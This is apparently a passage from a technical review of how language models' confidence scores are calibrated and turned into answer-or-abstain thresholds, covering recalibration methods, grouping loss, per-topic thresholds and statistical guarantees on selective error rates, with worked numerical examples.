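For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. When the event happens, the 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 70% prediction. When it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores 1.10 lower. On average it scores about 0.15 lower, so training should favour 70%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the two differences the same size. Training then favours the 90% prediction, because it scores higher 70% of the time. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to 99% for every event more likely than not, and to 1% for every event less likely than not.

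The outcomes in the gene experiment were partly random, unlike the fixed answer to a factual question. The same bias could still affect a model trained to report its confidence, because its sampled responses may all give the same answer and differ only in their stated confidence.

### Comparing scores as inputs to a threshold

| Score | Extra cost per answer | Needs token probabilities | Main difficulty for a threshold |
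|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Yes | Depends on wording; close to 100% after long reasoning |
| P(True) | One short query | Yes | Often overconfident before recalibration |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or a short query | No | Few distinct values, mostly high |
| Agreement among 10 samples | Nine more answers | No | At most ten levels; misses consistent mistakes |

Stated confidence is used largely because many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, but it is often the weaker score. P(True) had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in 10 of the 12 model versions that Moon tested, even though Moon computed stated confidence by averaging over the probabilities of all the numbers the model might have stated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on multiple-choice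 questions, where differences in wording don't matter. Across four models without extended reasoning, the AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

Kumaran also asked each model, in a separate step, whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. After Kumaran controlled for token probability, stated confidence still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. A model that acts in line with its stated confidence may therefore still be badly calibrated, so checking its calibration requires grading its answers.

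When most of a model's stated confidences are close to 100%, an abstention threshold filters out few answers. In nine of Moon's 12 model versions, at least 84% of stated confidences were 90% or higher, but none of the 12 answered more than 61% of the questions correctly.

Coarse scores cause a separate problem, which recalibration can't solve. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score with V distinct values offers at most V operating points, because a cutoff must treat all answers with the same score alike. Dai and Wang found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values from 0 to 100, and that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, so a system that applies a cutoff to its stated confidence must answer at least 68% of the questions or none. If an answer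 needs a 75% chance of being right, the system should answer all the questions scored 100, because 79% of those answers are right. If the threshold is 90%, it would have to withhold them all, including any that a finer score could have shown to be safe.

Asking instead for a number from 0 to 20 helped each model separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better, but a scale with 21 values is still coarse. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that stated confidence stayed concentrated on a handful of values even in models trained with a calibration reward. Their method reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the relative probability of the high-confidence token as the score. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, but the method requires training the model and access to its token probabilities.

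Drawing more samples doesn't guarantee a better confidence score. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence were 90% accurate, while the tenth with the most agreement among ten samples were 87% accurate. The top tenth according to the paper's own estimator were 98% accurate. For a system with a 95% accuracy threshold, the choice of confidence measure could determine whether it can answer any questions.

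## Moving the threshold when confidence is miscalibrated

A miscalibrated score can still lead to good decisions, provided someone has measured its calibration curve. Write c(s) for the share of correct answers among those with score s. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, releasing an answer with score s earns on average

c(s) − λ × (1 − c(s)) = (1 + λ) × (c(s) − t)

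where t = λ / (1 + λ) is the threshold. The system should release the answer if this is positive, which means if c(s) > t. When the curve is increasing, that holds for every score above the point where the curve reaches t, so the right score threshold is the s that solves

c(s) = t

For example, if 75% of the answers scored 0.90 are correct, a system that should answer only when its chance of being correct is at least t = 75% needs a score threshold of 0.90. When scores take only a few values and none has a share of correct answers exactly equal to t, the system should start answering at the lowest score whose share exceeds t.

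An operator can apply the correction by comparing the original scores with the new score threshold, or by recalibrating, which means replacing each score s with c(s) and comparing the result with t. Both methods release the same answers. Moving the score threshold requires knowing only where the curve crosses t, while recalibration requires knowing the whole curve but then works for any error penalty.

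*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule based only on the score can do better than comparing c(s) with t. Such a rule must treat answers with the same score alike, so the best it can do is use their average gain, which is the expression above. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions in general, such as whether to treat a post as hate speech or, here, whether to release an answer.

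### Stretched and shifted confidence

A common form of overconfidence multiplies the true log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), by a factor greater than 1, where q is the true probability of being correct. If the factor is 2, the model's raw odds are the square of the true odds. A threshold of 75% on the true probability corresponds to true odds of 3 to 1 and raw odds of 9 to 1, so the threshold on the raw score should be 0.90.

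If the system uses 0.75 as its score threshold anyway, it releases answers with raw odds as low as 3 to 1. An answer at that threshold has true odds of only √3, or about 1.73 to 1, which is a probability of 0.634. With a 3-point penalty, such an answer loses 4 × (0.75 − 0.634), or about 0.46 points, on average.

Below 50%, the correction lowers the score threshold, because the stretching makes low scores too low. A threshold of 25% corresponds to true odds of 1 to 3, which the stretching turns into 1 to 9, so the score threshold should be 0.10. A system that kept the raw 0.25 would wrongly withhold answers with a true probability between 0.25 and 0.366.

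If a model has a constant upward bias, such as raw odds that are always three times the true odds, the score threshold has to be higher than the intended threshold on the true probability, whatever that is.

| Threshold t | Score threshold if log-odds are doubled | Score threshold if odds are tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.964 |

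Both kinds of overconfidence need the same correction at 75%, so someone who checked the model only there would not know which kind it had. They could set the score threshold badly wrong if the penalty changed.

Temperature scaling undoes the stretching by dividing the log-odds by a constant T. For an error penalty of λ, the raw odds at the score threshold must therefore be λ^T. On a two-option question, a 75% threshold would require a score threshold of 0.92 at the temperature of 2.19 that Moon fitted to OLMo 3 before preference optimisation, and 0.98 at the temperature of 3.57 fitted afterwards.

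Platt scaling corrects both kinds of error by fitting a logistic regression to graded answers. It replaces the raw log-odds z with αz + β, where α corrects the stretching and β corrects the shift. Terven and colleagues applied it to P(True), which raised utility on trivia questions from negative to slightly positive.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows why the shift in Platt scaling matters. Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other, so if every stated confidence is above 50% and the model is right less than half the time, no temperature can make the scores accurate. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge science questions right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. The best temperature lowered the error to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. But the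 model's scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516, where chance is 0.5), so nearly all the corrected scores must lie close to 25%, and a 75% threshold would presumably withhold every answer.

### What a wrong threshold costs

The gain from releasing an answer also gives the loss from a wrong score threshold. Each answer that the system wrongly releases or wrongly withholds costs, on average,

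(1 + λ) × |t − c(s)|

and the other answers cost nothing. The total loss is the sum over the wrongly handled answers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive the same expression for any set of payoffs, with a general factor in place of 1 + λ.

Consider an invented test with a 3-point penalty, and therefore a 75% threshold, in which a model gives 200 answers at each of three scores:

| Score | Share correct | Right | Wrong | Points if released |
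|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 88% | 176 | 24 | +104 |
| 0.85 | 74% | 148 | 52 | −8 |
| 0.75 | 62% | 124 | 76 | −104 |

If the scores are taken at face value, the system releases all 600 answers, because none is scored below 75%, and ends up with −8 points. With a score threshold of 0.90, it releases only the first group and earns 104. The wrong threshold therefore loses 112 points, 104 of them from the group scored 0.75. The group scored 0.85 is almost as overconfident but loses only 8 points, because its accuracy is so close to 75%. With 200 answers, nobody could be sure which side of 75% its accuracy is on, but releasing or withholding the group changes the total very little.

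The overconfidence in the group scored 0.95 loses no points, because the system should release those answers anyway. With a 1-point penalty, the same would be true of all three groups, because more than half the answers in each are correct. With a 9-point penalty, the threshold is 90%, so the system releases the answers scored 0.95 even though only 88% of them are correct, and it loses 40 points. The ECE is about 0.10 in every case.

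This explains why calibration error is a poor guide to whether recalibration is worthwhile. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained classifiers on 14 hate-speech datasets, with thresholds between 1% and 99%. They used the formula above to estimate the loss from miscalibration, then compared that estimate with the measured gain in utility from recalibration. The estimate explained 88% of the variation in the gain, while ECE and three similar measures explained very little.

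### Changing the penalty instead of the score

When a model decides for itself whether to answer, the operator has no score to correct, but can compensate for inflated confidence by changing the payoffs the model is given. If a model whose log-odds are twice the true ones is told that a wrong answer loses 3 points, it answers whenever its confidence is above 75%, even though such an answer may be only 63.4% likely to be right. To set the threshold at a true probability of 75%, the operator has to tell the model to answer only above 90% confidence, or equivalently that a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the payoffs give credit for abstaining instead, the credit has to rise from 0.75 to 0.90 of a point.

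The real penalty is still 3 points, and evaluators should score the model with it. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) distinguish between using a threshold to turn predictions into decisions and using it to express the penalties by which people judge those decisions. The same threshold can do both when predictions are calibrated, but may not when they are miscalibrated.

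The adjusted penalty depends on the kind of overconfidence. If the model's confidence doubles the true log-odds, the adjusted penalty is the square of the real penalty, so a 1-point penalty doesn't change. If it triples the true odds, the adjusted penalty is three times the real penalty, so a 1-point penalty becomes 3 points.

Misstating the penalty is cruder than correcting a score because it makes the model more cautious on every question, including any where its confidence was already accurate. If a calibrated model faced questions with q spread evenly between 0 and 1, a stated penalty of 9 would cut its utility from 0.125 to 0.08 points per question.

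The method relies on the model's decisions following its confidence, and they may follow it only loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that recalibrated confidence was by far the best predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions, ahead of question difficulty. But the model shifted only gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. A 0.1 rise lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. For such a model, changing the penalty might at best move this gradual shift to a higher or lower range of confidence.

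### Knowing only how large the error could be

An operator may have no calibration curve for the questions the system will face, but be willing to assume that no score is wrong by more than some amount. Rothblum and Yona work out which score threshold then minimises the worst possible loss. If scores can be off by up to 0.10 in either direction, a threshold between 10% and 90% does not need to change. With a threshold of 75%, for example, an answer scored 0.75 might really be 65% or 85% likely to be right, and the loss from releasing it in the first case equals the loss from withholding it in the second.

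The two risks are no longer equal near the ends of the scale. With a threshold of 92%, an answer scored 0.92 might be only 82% likely to be right, which is 10 points below the threshold, but its chance of being right can't exceed 100%, which is only 8 points above. If the score threshold is raised to 0.94, an answer with that score can be at most 8 points off the 92% threshold in either direction. From a threshold of 95% upwards, the cautious choice is to withhold every answer. At very low thresholds, the same reasoning leads to a lower score threshold and eventually to releasing every answer.

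This rule can be too cautious in practice. In Rothblum and Yona's tests on data from patients with brain injuries, the version based on the largest error at any score often did worse than the ordinary threshold, while a version based on the average error gave small gains. Both versions are designed for cases where we don't know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If we know it is overconfident, even a rough calibration curve is more informative than a limit on the size of its errors.

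### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Recalibrating confidence scores with an increasing map doesn't change the ranking of answers. Shen gives a short proof that the risk-coverage curve therefore doesn't change either, because any cutoff on the new score releases the same answers as some cutoff on the old score.

In the invented test with three groups, a cutoff can release 200 answers with a selective risk of 12%, 400 with a risk of 19%, or all 600 with 25%. Recalibration helps the system choose the best of these options for a given penalty, but it can't produce 400 answers with a risk of 12%.

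*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measured how far image classifiers fell short of an ideal ordering, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, because averaging can reorder the predictions.

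Questions with more than two options are a small exception, because the effect of temperature scaling on the top option then depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed. Suppose the model gives 0.62 to its answer on one question and 0.19 to each of two alternatives, while on another it gives 0.60 to its answer and 0.40 to a single alternative. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to 0.47 and the second to 0.55, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot note that such changes can improve the ranking slightly but consider the effect inherently limited.

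Some recalibration methods can also lose information by merging scores. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function to the graded answers, and every score on the same step gets the same corrected value. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, which left fewer possible cutoffs. Shen therefore prefers Platt scaling, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for a similar reason. But isotonic regression gave the highest utility of the five recalibration methods that Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared. These findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Merging scores leaves fewer levels of coverage to choose from, but for a single known threshold it matters only if the merged scores belong on different sides of that threshold.

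### Curves that are not increasing

A single score threshold may not be enough if the calibration curve falls anywhere, meaning that accuracy drops as the score rises. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, which sets the threshold at 75%. If 200 answers scored 0.95 are 70% correct, 200 scored 0.85 are 80% correct, and 200 scored 0.75 are 60% correct, the system should release only the middle group, which earns 40 points. But any cutoff that releases the middle group also releases the top group, which loses 40 points.

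A dip like this could arise if the model has learned some popular misconceptions so firmly that it is most confident when repeating them. It could also be due to chance, so we need more data before basing a rule on it.

Recalibration still works here if the map it uses can follow the dip. The corrected scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the second exceeds 0.75. Since this map is not increasing, it reorders the answers and improves the ranking. Isotonic regression cannot make this correction because it assumes that the curve never falls. It would merge the top two groups at 0.75, where releasing them gains nothing on average.

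When the calibration curve is flat, answers are equally accurate at every confidence score. Recalibration then gives them all the same value, so the system must either release all of them or abstain on all of them. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy across instruction-tuned models.

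### Grouping loss

Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, answers with the same score can differ widely in their probability of being correct. Suppose a group of answers has a score of 0.75, and exactly 75% of them are correct. Half have a true probability of 0.95 and half of 0.55, perhaps because they concern different topics. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, releasing the whole group earns zero points on average, the same as withholding it. If the system could tell the halves apart, it would release only the answers with a probability of 0.95. Those would earn an average of 4 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.8 points each, or 0.4 points per question over the whole group.

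Researchers call this variation grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it as the variance of the true probability among answers with the same score:

GL(s) = Var(q | score = s)

In the example it is 0.2² = 0.04. An increasing recalibration leaves it as it was, because the same answers still share a score.

Grouping loss matters only if it puts answers on both sides of the threshold. That is most likely when the group's average is near the threshold, as this comparison shows for groups in which each half is again 0.2 away from the average:

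| Average of the group | True probabilities of the halves | Gain from telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 and 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row the system should withhold both halves, so telling them apart changes nothing.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the variance limits the gain without fully determining it. For a group exactly at the threshold, the gain per question is at least (1 + λ) × GL and at most (1 + λ) × √GL / 2. With a 3-point penalty and a variance of 0.04, these limits are 0.16 and 0.4 points, so the half-and-half group reaches the maximum. A group would reach the minimum if most of its answers had a true probability of 0.75 of being right and the rest were certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

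A wrong decision caused by miscalibration does no harm if the group of answers it affects has an average accuracy exactly at the threshold, and more harm the further the average is from it. By contrast, once an operator has corrected the score threshold, a more informative score would help most with answers near it.

In the hate-speech experiments, the estimated grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much fine-tuning and other more extensive methods improved on recalibration. Standard measures such as ECE, the Brier score and AUROC explained at most a tenth. The experiments used ordinary classifiers, so the figures may differ for language models judging their own answers.

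### Separate thresholds for classes or topics

Using a different score threshold for each kind of case can reduce grouping loss. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) propose this for classifiers with inaccurate probabilities. They consider two overlapping classes in which the classifier overestimates the probability of the first and underestimates that of the second. A single threshold then accepts too many cases of the first class and rejects too many of the second. Raising it reduces the first error but worsens the second. A higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can correct both.

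Fumera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class with a step-by-step search. The search starts with no rejections, tries raising each class's threshold by small amounts, and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when accuracy no longer improves or when a further change would exceed the permitted rejection rate. On optical and radar images of farmland with five types of ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison. This favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the real advantage was probably smaller.

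Factual questions have no fixed list of classes, but they can be grouped by topic instead. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is perfectly calibrated overall but too high for academic citations and too low for US state capitals. Multicalibration means calibrating a score within many such groups, which may overlap.

Separate curves give each topic its own score threshold. If the penalties are the same for every topic, t stays the same, and the score threshold for topic g is the s at which c_g(s) = t. Suppose the model's odds are three times too high for citations and three times too low for capitals. With t = 75%, the system should release citations only above a score of 0.90 and capitals only above 0.50.

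The differences between sets of questions can be much larger. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. The first temperature leaves a stated confidence of 99% at about 99%, while the second lowers it to 63%. A system with a 75% threshold should therefore release an answer with that stated confidence on ARC-Challenge but withhold it on TruthfulQA.

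Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem within a single type of question. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence in each answer by agreement among samples. Calibration was close to ideal overall, but when they split the people by nationality, it was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Confidence was also less accurate for less well-known people.

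Nobody had to choose the groups by hand for the correction that Chen and colleagues proposed. A decision tree divided the questions into eight groups, using the model's internal representation of each question, and isotonic regression then recalibrated each group separately. For LLaMA-7B's answers about who composed a song, the results were:

| Treatment of the score | Brier score | Grouping loss |
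|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.047 |
| One recalibration for all answers | 0.339 | 0.088 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 0.271 | 0.009 |

Recalibrating all the answers together nearly doubled the grouping loss, probably because isotonic regression merged scores and so grouped more varied answers together. Separate recalibration removed most of that loss. In other cases the benefit was small, and on open-ended questions the method had no advantage. The models tested are also several generations old.

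*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) forms groups from the model's reasoning as well as the question. Another language model reads the reasoning and answers a set of diagnostic questions about it, and its answers determine which groups the response belongs to. Two responses on the same topic with the same initial score can then receive different probabilities.

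Adding groups leaves fewer graded answers for estimating each group's curve. If 1,000 answers are divided evenly among eight groups, each curve is estimated from only 125 answers, of which perhaps a dozen are near the threshold. Very fine groups can therefore make decisions worse, even though they reduce grouping loss in principle. In the hate-speech experiments, recalibrating by region helped less than fine-tuning the classifier or training a second model on its outputs, but it took much less computing time. One version of the second-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

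## Setting the threshold from labelled answers with a limit on errors

Recalibration needs enough graded answers to show how accuracy changes with the score. An operator who only wants to keep the error rate below a limit can skip recalibration and choose a score threshold directly from graded answers. This works even if the score is badly calibrated, because the method uses only how the score ranks answers. If the ranking is poor, the limit still holds, but the system may answer few questions or none.

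The procedure below follows the one that Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*:

1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 5%, and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, also often 5%.
2. List K candidate score thresholds before looking at any grades.
3. Have the model answer a held-out set of questions, then record each answer's score and grade it.
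4. For each candidate, count the answers it would release (n) and how many of those are wrong (k).
5. Calculate an upper bound on the candidate's true selective risk, with confidence 1 − δ/K.
6. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, keep the one that releases the most answers. If there are none, these data can't certify the limit.

The usual choice in step 5 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of b that solves

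Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/K, summing over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n answers if the true error rate is b. This probability would be lower at any higher error rate.

### How many answers it takes

With only one candidate threshold and no errors among the released answers, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. Certifying a selective risk below 5% then requires 0.95ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes at least 59 released answers. If one of the released answers is wrong, at least 93 are needed.

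| Wrong answers | Released answers needed, 1 candidate | Released answers needed, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 |

These figures count only released answers. If the threshold releases 20% of questions, 59 answers require about 295 graded questions. The figures are also minimums, which are enough only if every released answer is correct. A system with a true selective risk of 2% is well within the limit but would usually fail this test, because it has only a 30% chance of giving 59 answers without an error. With 1,000 released answers, a system can pass with up to 38 errors. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 released answers with no errors.

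A simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. It would need 600 correct answers instead of 59. Dong and Shinnou compared the two bounds on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using seven open models and 100 random splits of the data. At a 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the models. The Clopper-Pearson bound gave one in every split for four of them.

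### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

A 95% upper bound on the error rate can be too low one time in 20. If 20 candidate thresholds were all slightly too risky and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice, candidates are tested on many of the same answers, which lowers this chance, but choosing the passing candidate with the most coverage still favours thresholds whose error rate in the sample was low by chance.

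Dividing δ by the number of candidates, as in step 5, fixes this but requires more data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reduces the extra data needed by using a binary search. The search tests a threshold in the middle of the ranking, then moves to a lower one if that threshold passes and a higher one if it fails. With 5,000 graded examples this takes 13 tests, so δ is divided by 13.

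Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that binary search may not end at a threshold that meets the limit. The search relies on the error rate among released answers (the selective risk) falling steadily as the threshold rises, but that rate can also go up. If one of ten released answers is wrong and a stricter threshold withholds a correct one, the error rate goes from 10% to about 11%.

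Another fix is to test the candidates in a fixed order, starting with a strict one and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of δ, because the procedure can return a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in the order passes its single test. For a 5% limit, the starting threshold must release at least 59 answers, since with fewer it would fail even if none were wrong.

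Dong and Shinnou cite this approach as the reason for not dividing δ in their experiments. But their proof doesn't cover their published algorithm, because the algorithm scans every score and continues after a failure. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a 10% limit produced an average selective risk of 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one split in eight exceeded the limit, although chance variation in the test halves would account for some of these.

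In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) counted such violations. They used half of the ARC-Challenge science questions to choose a threshold from 100 candidates, without a correction, and tested it on the other half. Across 500 random splits and three models, the selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of cases, compared with the intended 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. But the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size, so the uncorrected search and chance variation in the test halves are more likely explanations. For Qwen3-4B, halving δ lowered the violations from 11% to 5.4%.

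### Errors per question and errors per answer

Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the chance that a question receives a wrong answer. If a system answers 20% of questions and 25% of its answers are wrong, 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer. A "5% error guarantee" could therefore describe a system that gets 25% of its answers wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit the error rate per question. Their basic rule uses conformal risk control, a way of setting a threshold from past examples without assuming a particular distribution. With n graded questions and a limit of α, it chooses the threshold with the most coverage for which

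(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for a possible wrong answer to the next question. With 1,000 graded questions and a 5% limit, 49 wrong answers are acceptable, even if the system releases only 196 answers. This rule needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried, because raising the threshold can never add a wrong answer and so can never increase the error rate per question.

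The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so the error rate at a particular threshold may exceed the limit. Markov's inequality bounds the error rate at an individual threshold, but only weakly. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rate is below α/δ, which is 100% when α and δ are both 5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test versions with confidence bounds like those above.

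In experiments with Gemini Pro, each answer's score was the number of ten further samples that agreed with it. The method kept errors per question within the limit on both datasets. With this score, the model abstained much less often than with token log-probabilities on a dataset with long answers, and about as often on TriviaQA.

An error rate over all questions, including those the model declined, is useful to an operator who counts the total harm from 1,000 questions. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions, because declined questions are irrelevant to that decision.

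### Guarantees for selective risk on average

The conformal rule has an obvious counterpart for selective risk, which is to require that

wrong answers released + 1 ≤ α × answers released

and choose the threshold with the most coverage. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this can fail. They construct a case with 25 graded answers and a limit of 20% in which the rule's selective risk, averaged over calibration sets, is 20.8%. A run of correct answers further down the ranking can bring a threshold back under the limit by chance, and the rule then selects it.

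Their remedy starts from an "anchor", a threshold that separate data show to be safely within the limit. The final calibration set can then extend coverage beyond the anchor, but only as far as the anchor's safety margin allows. Suppose the limit is 20%, and an anchor releases 600 of 1,000 answers with 60 errors. The rule may consider up to about 75 more answers. Even if all 75 were wrong, there would be 135 errors among 675 answers, which is exactly 20%. (The full formula also allows for the small chance that the anchor fails on the final calibration set.)

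This guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and a 95% confidence level applies to the data used to certify the anchor, not to the particular threshold an operator ends up with. Learn then Test, an older method designed to give high confidence in the chosen threshold, kept more answers in 51 of the 60 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report. On this evidence, an operator who will deploy a single threshold has little reason to prefer the anchored method.

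### A limit for every group

A system can meet a 10% limit overall while exceeding it on hard questions. Salem and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each group of questions and divide δ by the number of groups, so the limit should hold in all groups at once. On ARC-Challenge, the groups are three levels of difficulty, based on the model's own confidence. The system can still give an answer that fails its group's threshold if the answer passes a general threshold for the whole set. The method calibrates this threshold only on the questions the system hasn't answered using the group thresholds, because these tend to be harder.

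With this method, the selective risk never exceeded 10% in 500 splits for Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B, from 70% to 48% for Llama, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma 3 4B. Dividing δ accounts for only part of the loss, since Qwen3-4B's coverage was 58% without it. The full proof applies to a version that uses separate data for each level of the hierarchy. The experiments reused the same data across levels, which adds an error term that Salem and colleagues estimate to be small on average.

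### Measured coverage

| Method | Model and test | Limit on selective risk | Coverage | Selective risk in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| Confidence intervals, Dong and Shinnou | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5% | 72% | 4.2% |
| Confidence intervals, Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 5% | 62% | 4.0% |
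| One threshold, Salem and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 10% | 85% | 7.0% |
| Group thresholds, Salem and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 10% in each group | 48% | 1.8% |
| Anchored search, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 20% | 78% | 7.8% |
| Anchored search, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 20% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

The rows use different models, tests and limits, so they don't rank the methods. ResNet-50 is an image classifier, and its answer counts as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses. The guarantee in that row holds with 99.9% confidence instead of the usual 95%.

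The anchored search was very conservative on CommonsenseQA. Qwen2.5-32B got only about 16% of the questions wrong, so it could have answered all of them and stayed within the 20% limit. Much of this conservatism came from choosing the anchor with the largest safety margin. With the anchor that had the highest coverage, the system answered 99.97% of the questions.

Some error limits cannot be met with a given model and confidence score. With a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, Dong and Shinnou found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, the selective risk averaged 5.5%, above the limit. This kind of guarantee caps the fraction of all runs that return a bad threshold, and runs that return none count toward the total. When most runs return no threshold, most of the thresholds that are returned may have passed by chance.

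### Targeting an abstention rate

An operator can set a threshold for a target abstention rate without grading any answers. To withhold 30% of answers, the operator finds the score that 30% of a sample of answers fall below. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds carry over to new questions. Their system estimates the chance of success as a model works through a mathematics problem, and stops the model if the estimate falls below the threshold.

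The test set was repeatedly divided into random halves, with the threshold chosen on one half and the abstention rate measured on the other. For both models and both sets of problems, the average gap between the target and the actual rate was below 1.2 percentage points.

This result concerns how often the system abstains, but error rates can differ widely at the same abstention rate. When the system withheld 90% of Phi-3's answers, 99% of the rest were correct on school mathematics but only 64% on olympiad problems.

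### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the questions in deployment come from the same source. The formal condition is usually exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it. Splitting a test set randomly in half also guarantees it, so the experiments above can't show what happens when the questions change. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B with a single threshold exceeded the error limit in 47% of splits.

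The rest of the system has to stay the same too. With a 10% limit, switching Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised its selective risk from 7.3% to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold for that prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

The guarantees limit the error rate measured by the grader, which may differ from the true rate. On the dataset with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that a word-overlap rule misgraded 13 of 100 responses. They used a language model as the grader instead, but estimated that the error rate it measured could be up to 5 percentage points too low. With a 5% limit, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

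Marking correct answers wrong mostly reduces coverage. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration grades at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%. Most of its answers were correct, so most of the reversals marked correct answers wrong.

### When to set a limit instead of a cost

A limit on risk is the better specification when nobody can credibly estimate the harm from an error or an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A limit also suits an organisation that has promised its customers a certain error rate, because an outside auditor can check that promise without knowing how much harm an error does. It is also practical when the score ranks answers well but there are too few graded answers to estimate a calibration curve.

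When the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from declining to answer are both known, a threshold based on them is usually better than one based on a limit on the average error rate, which, like an accuracy target, allows some very unreliable answers.

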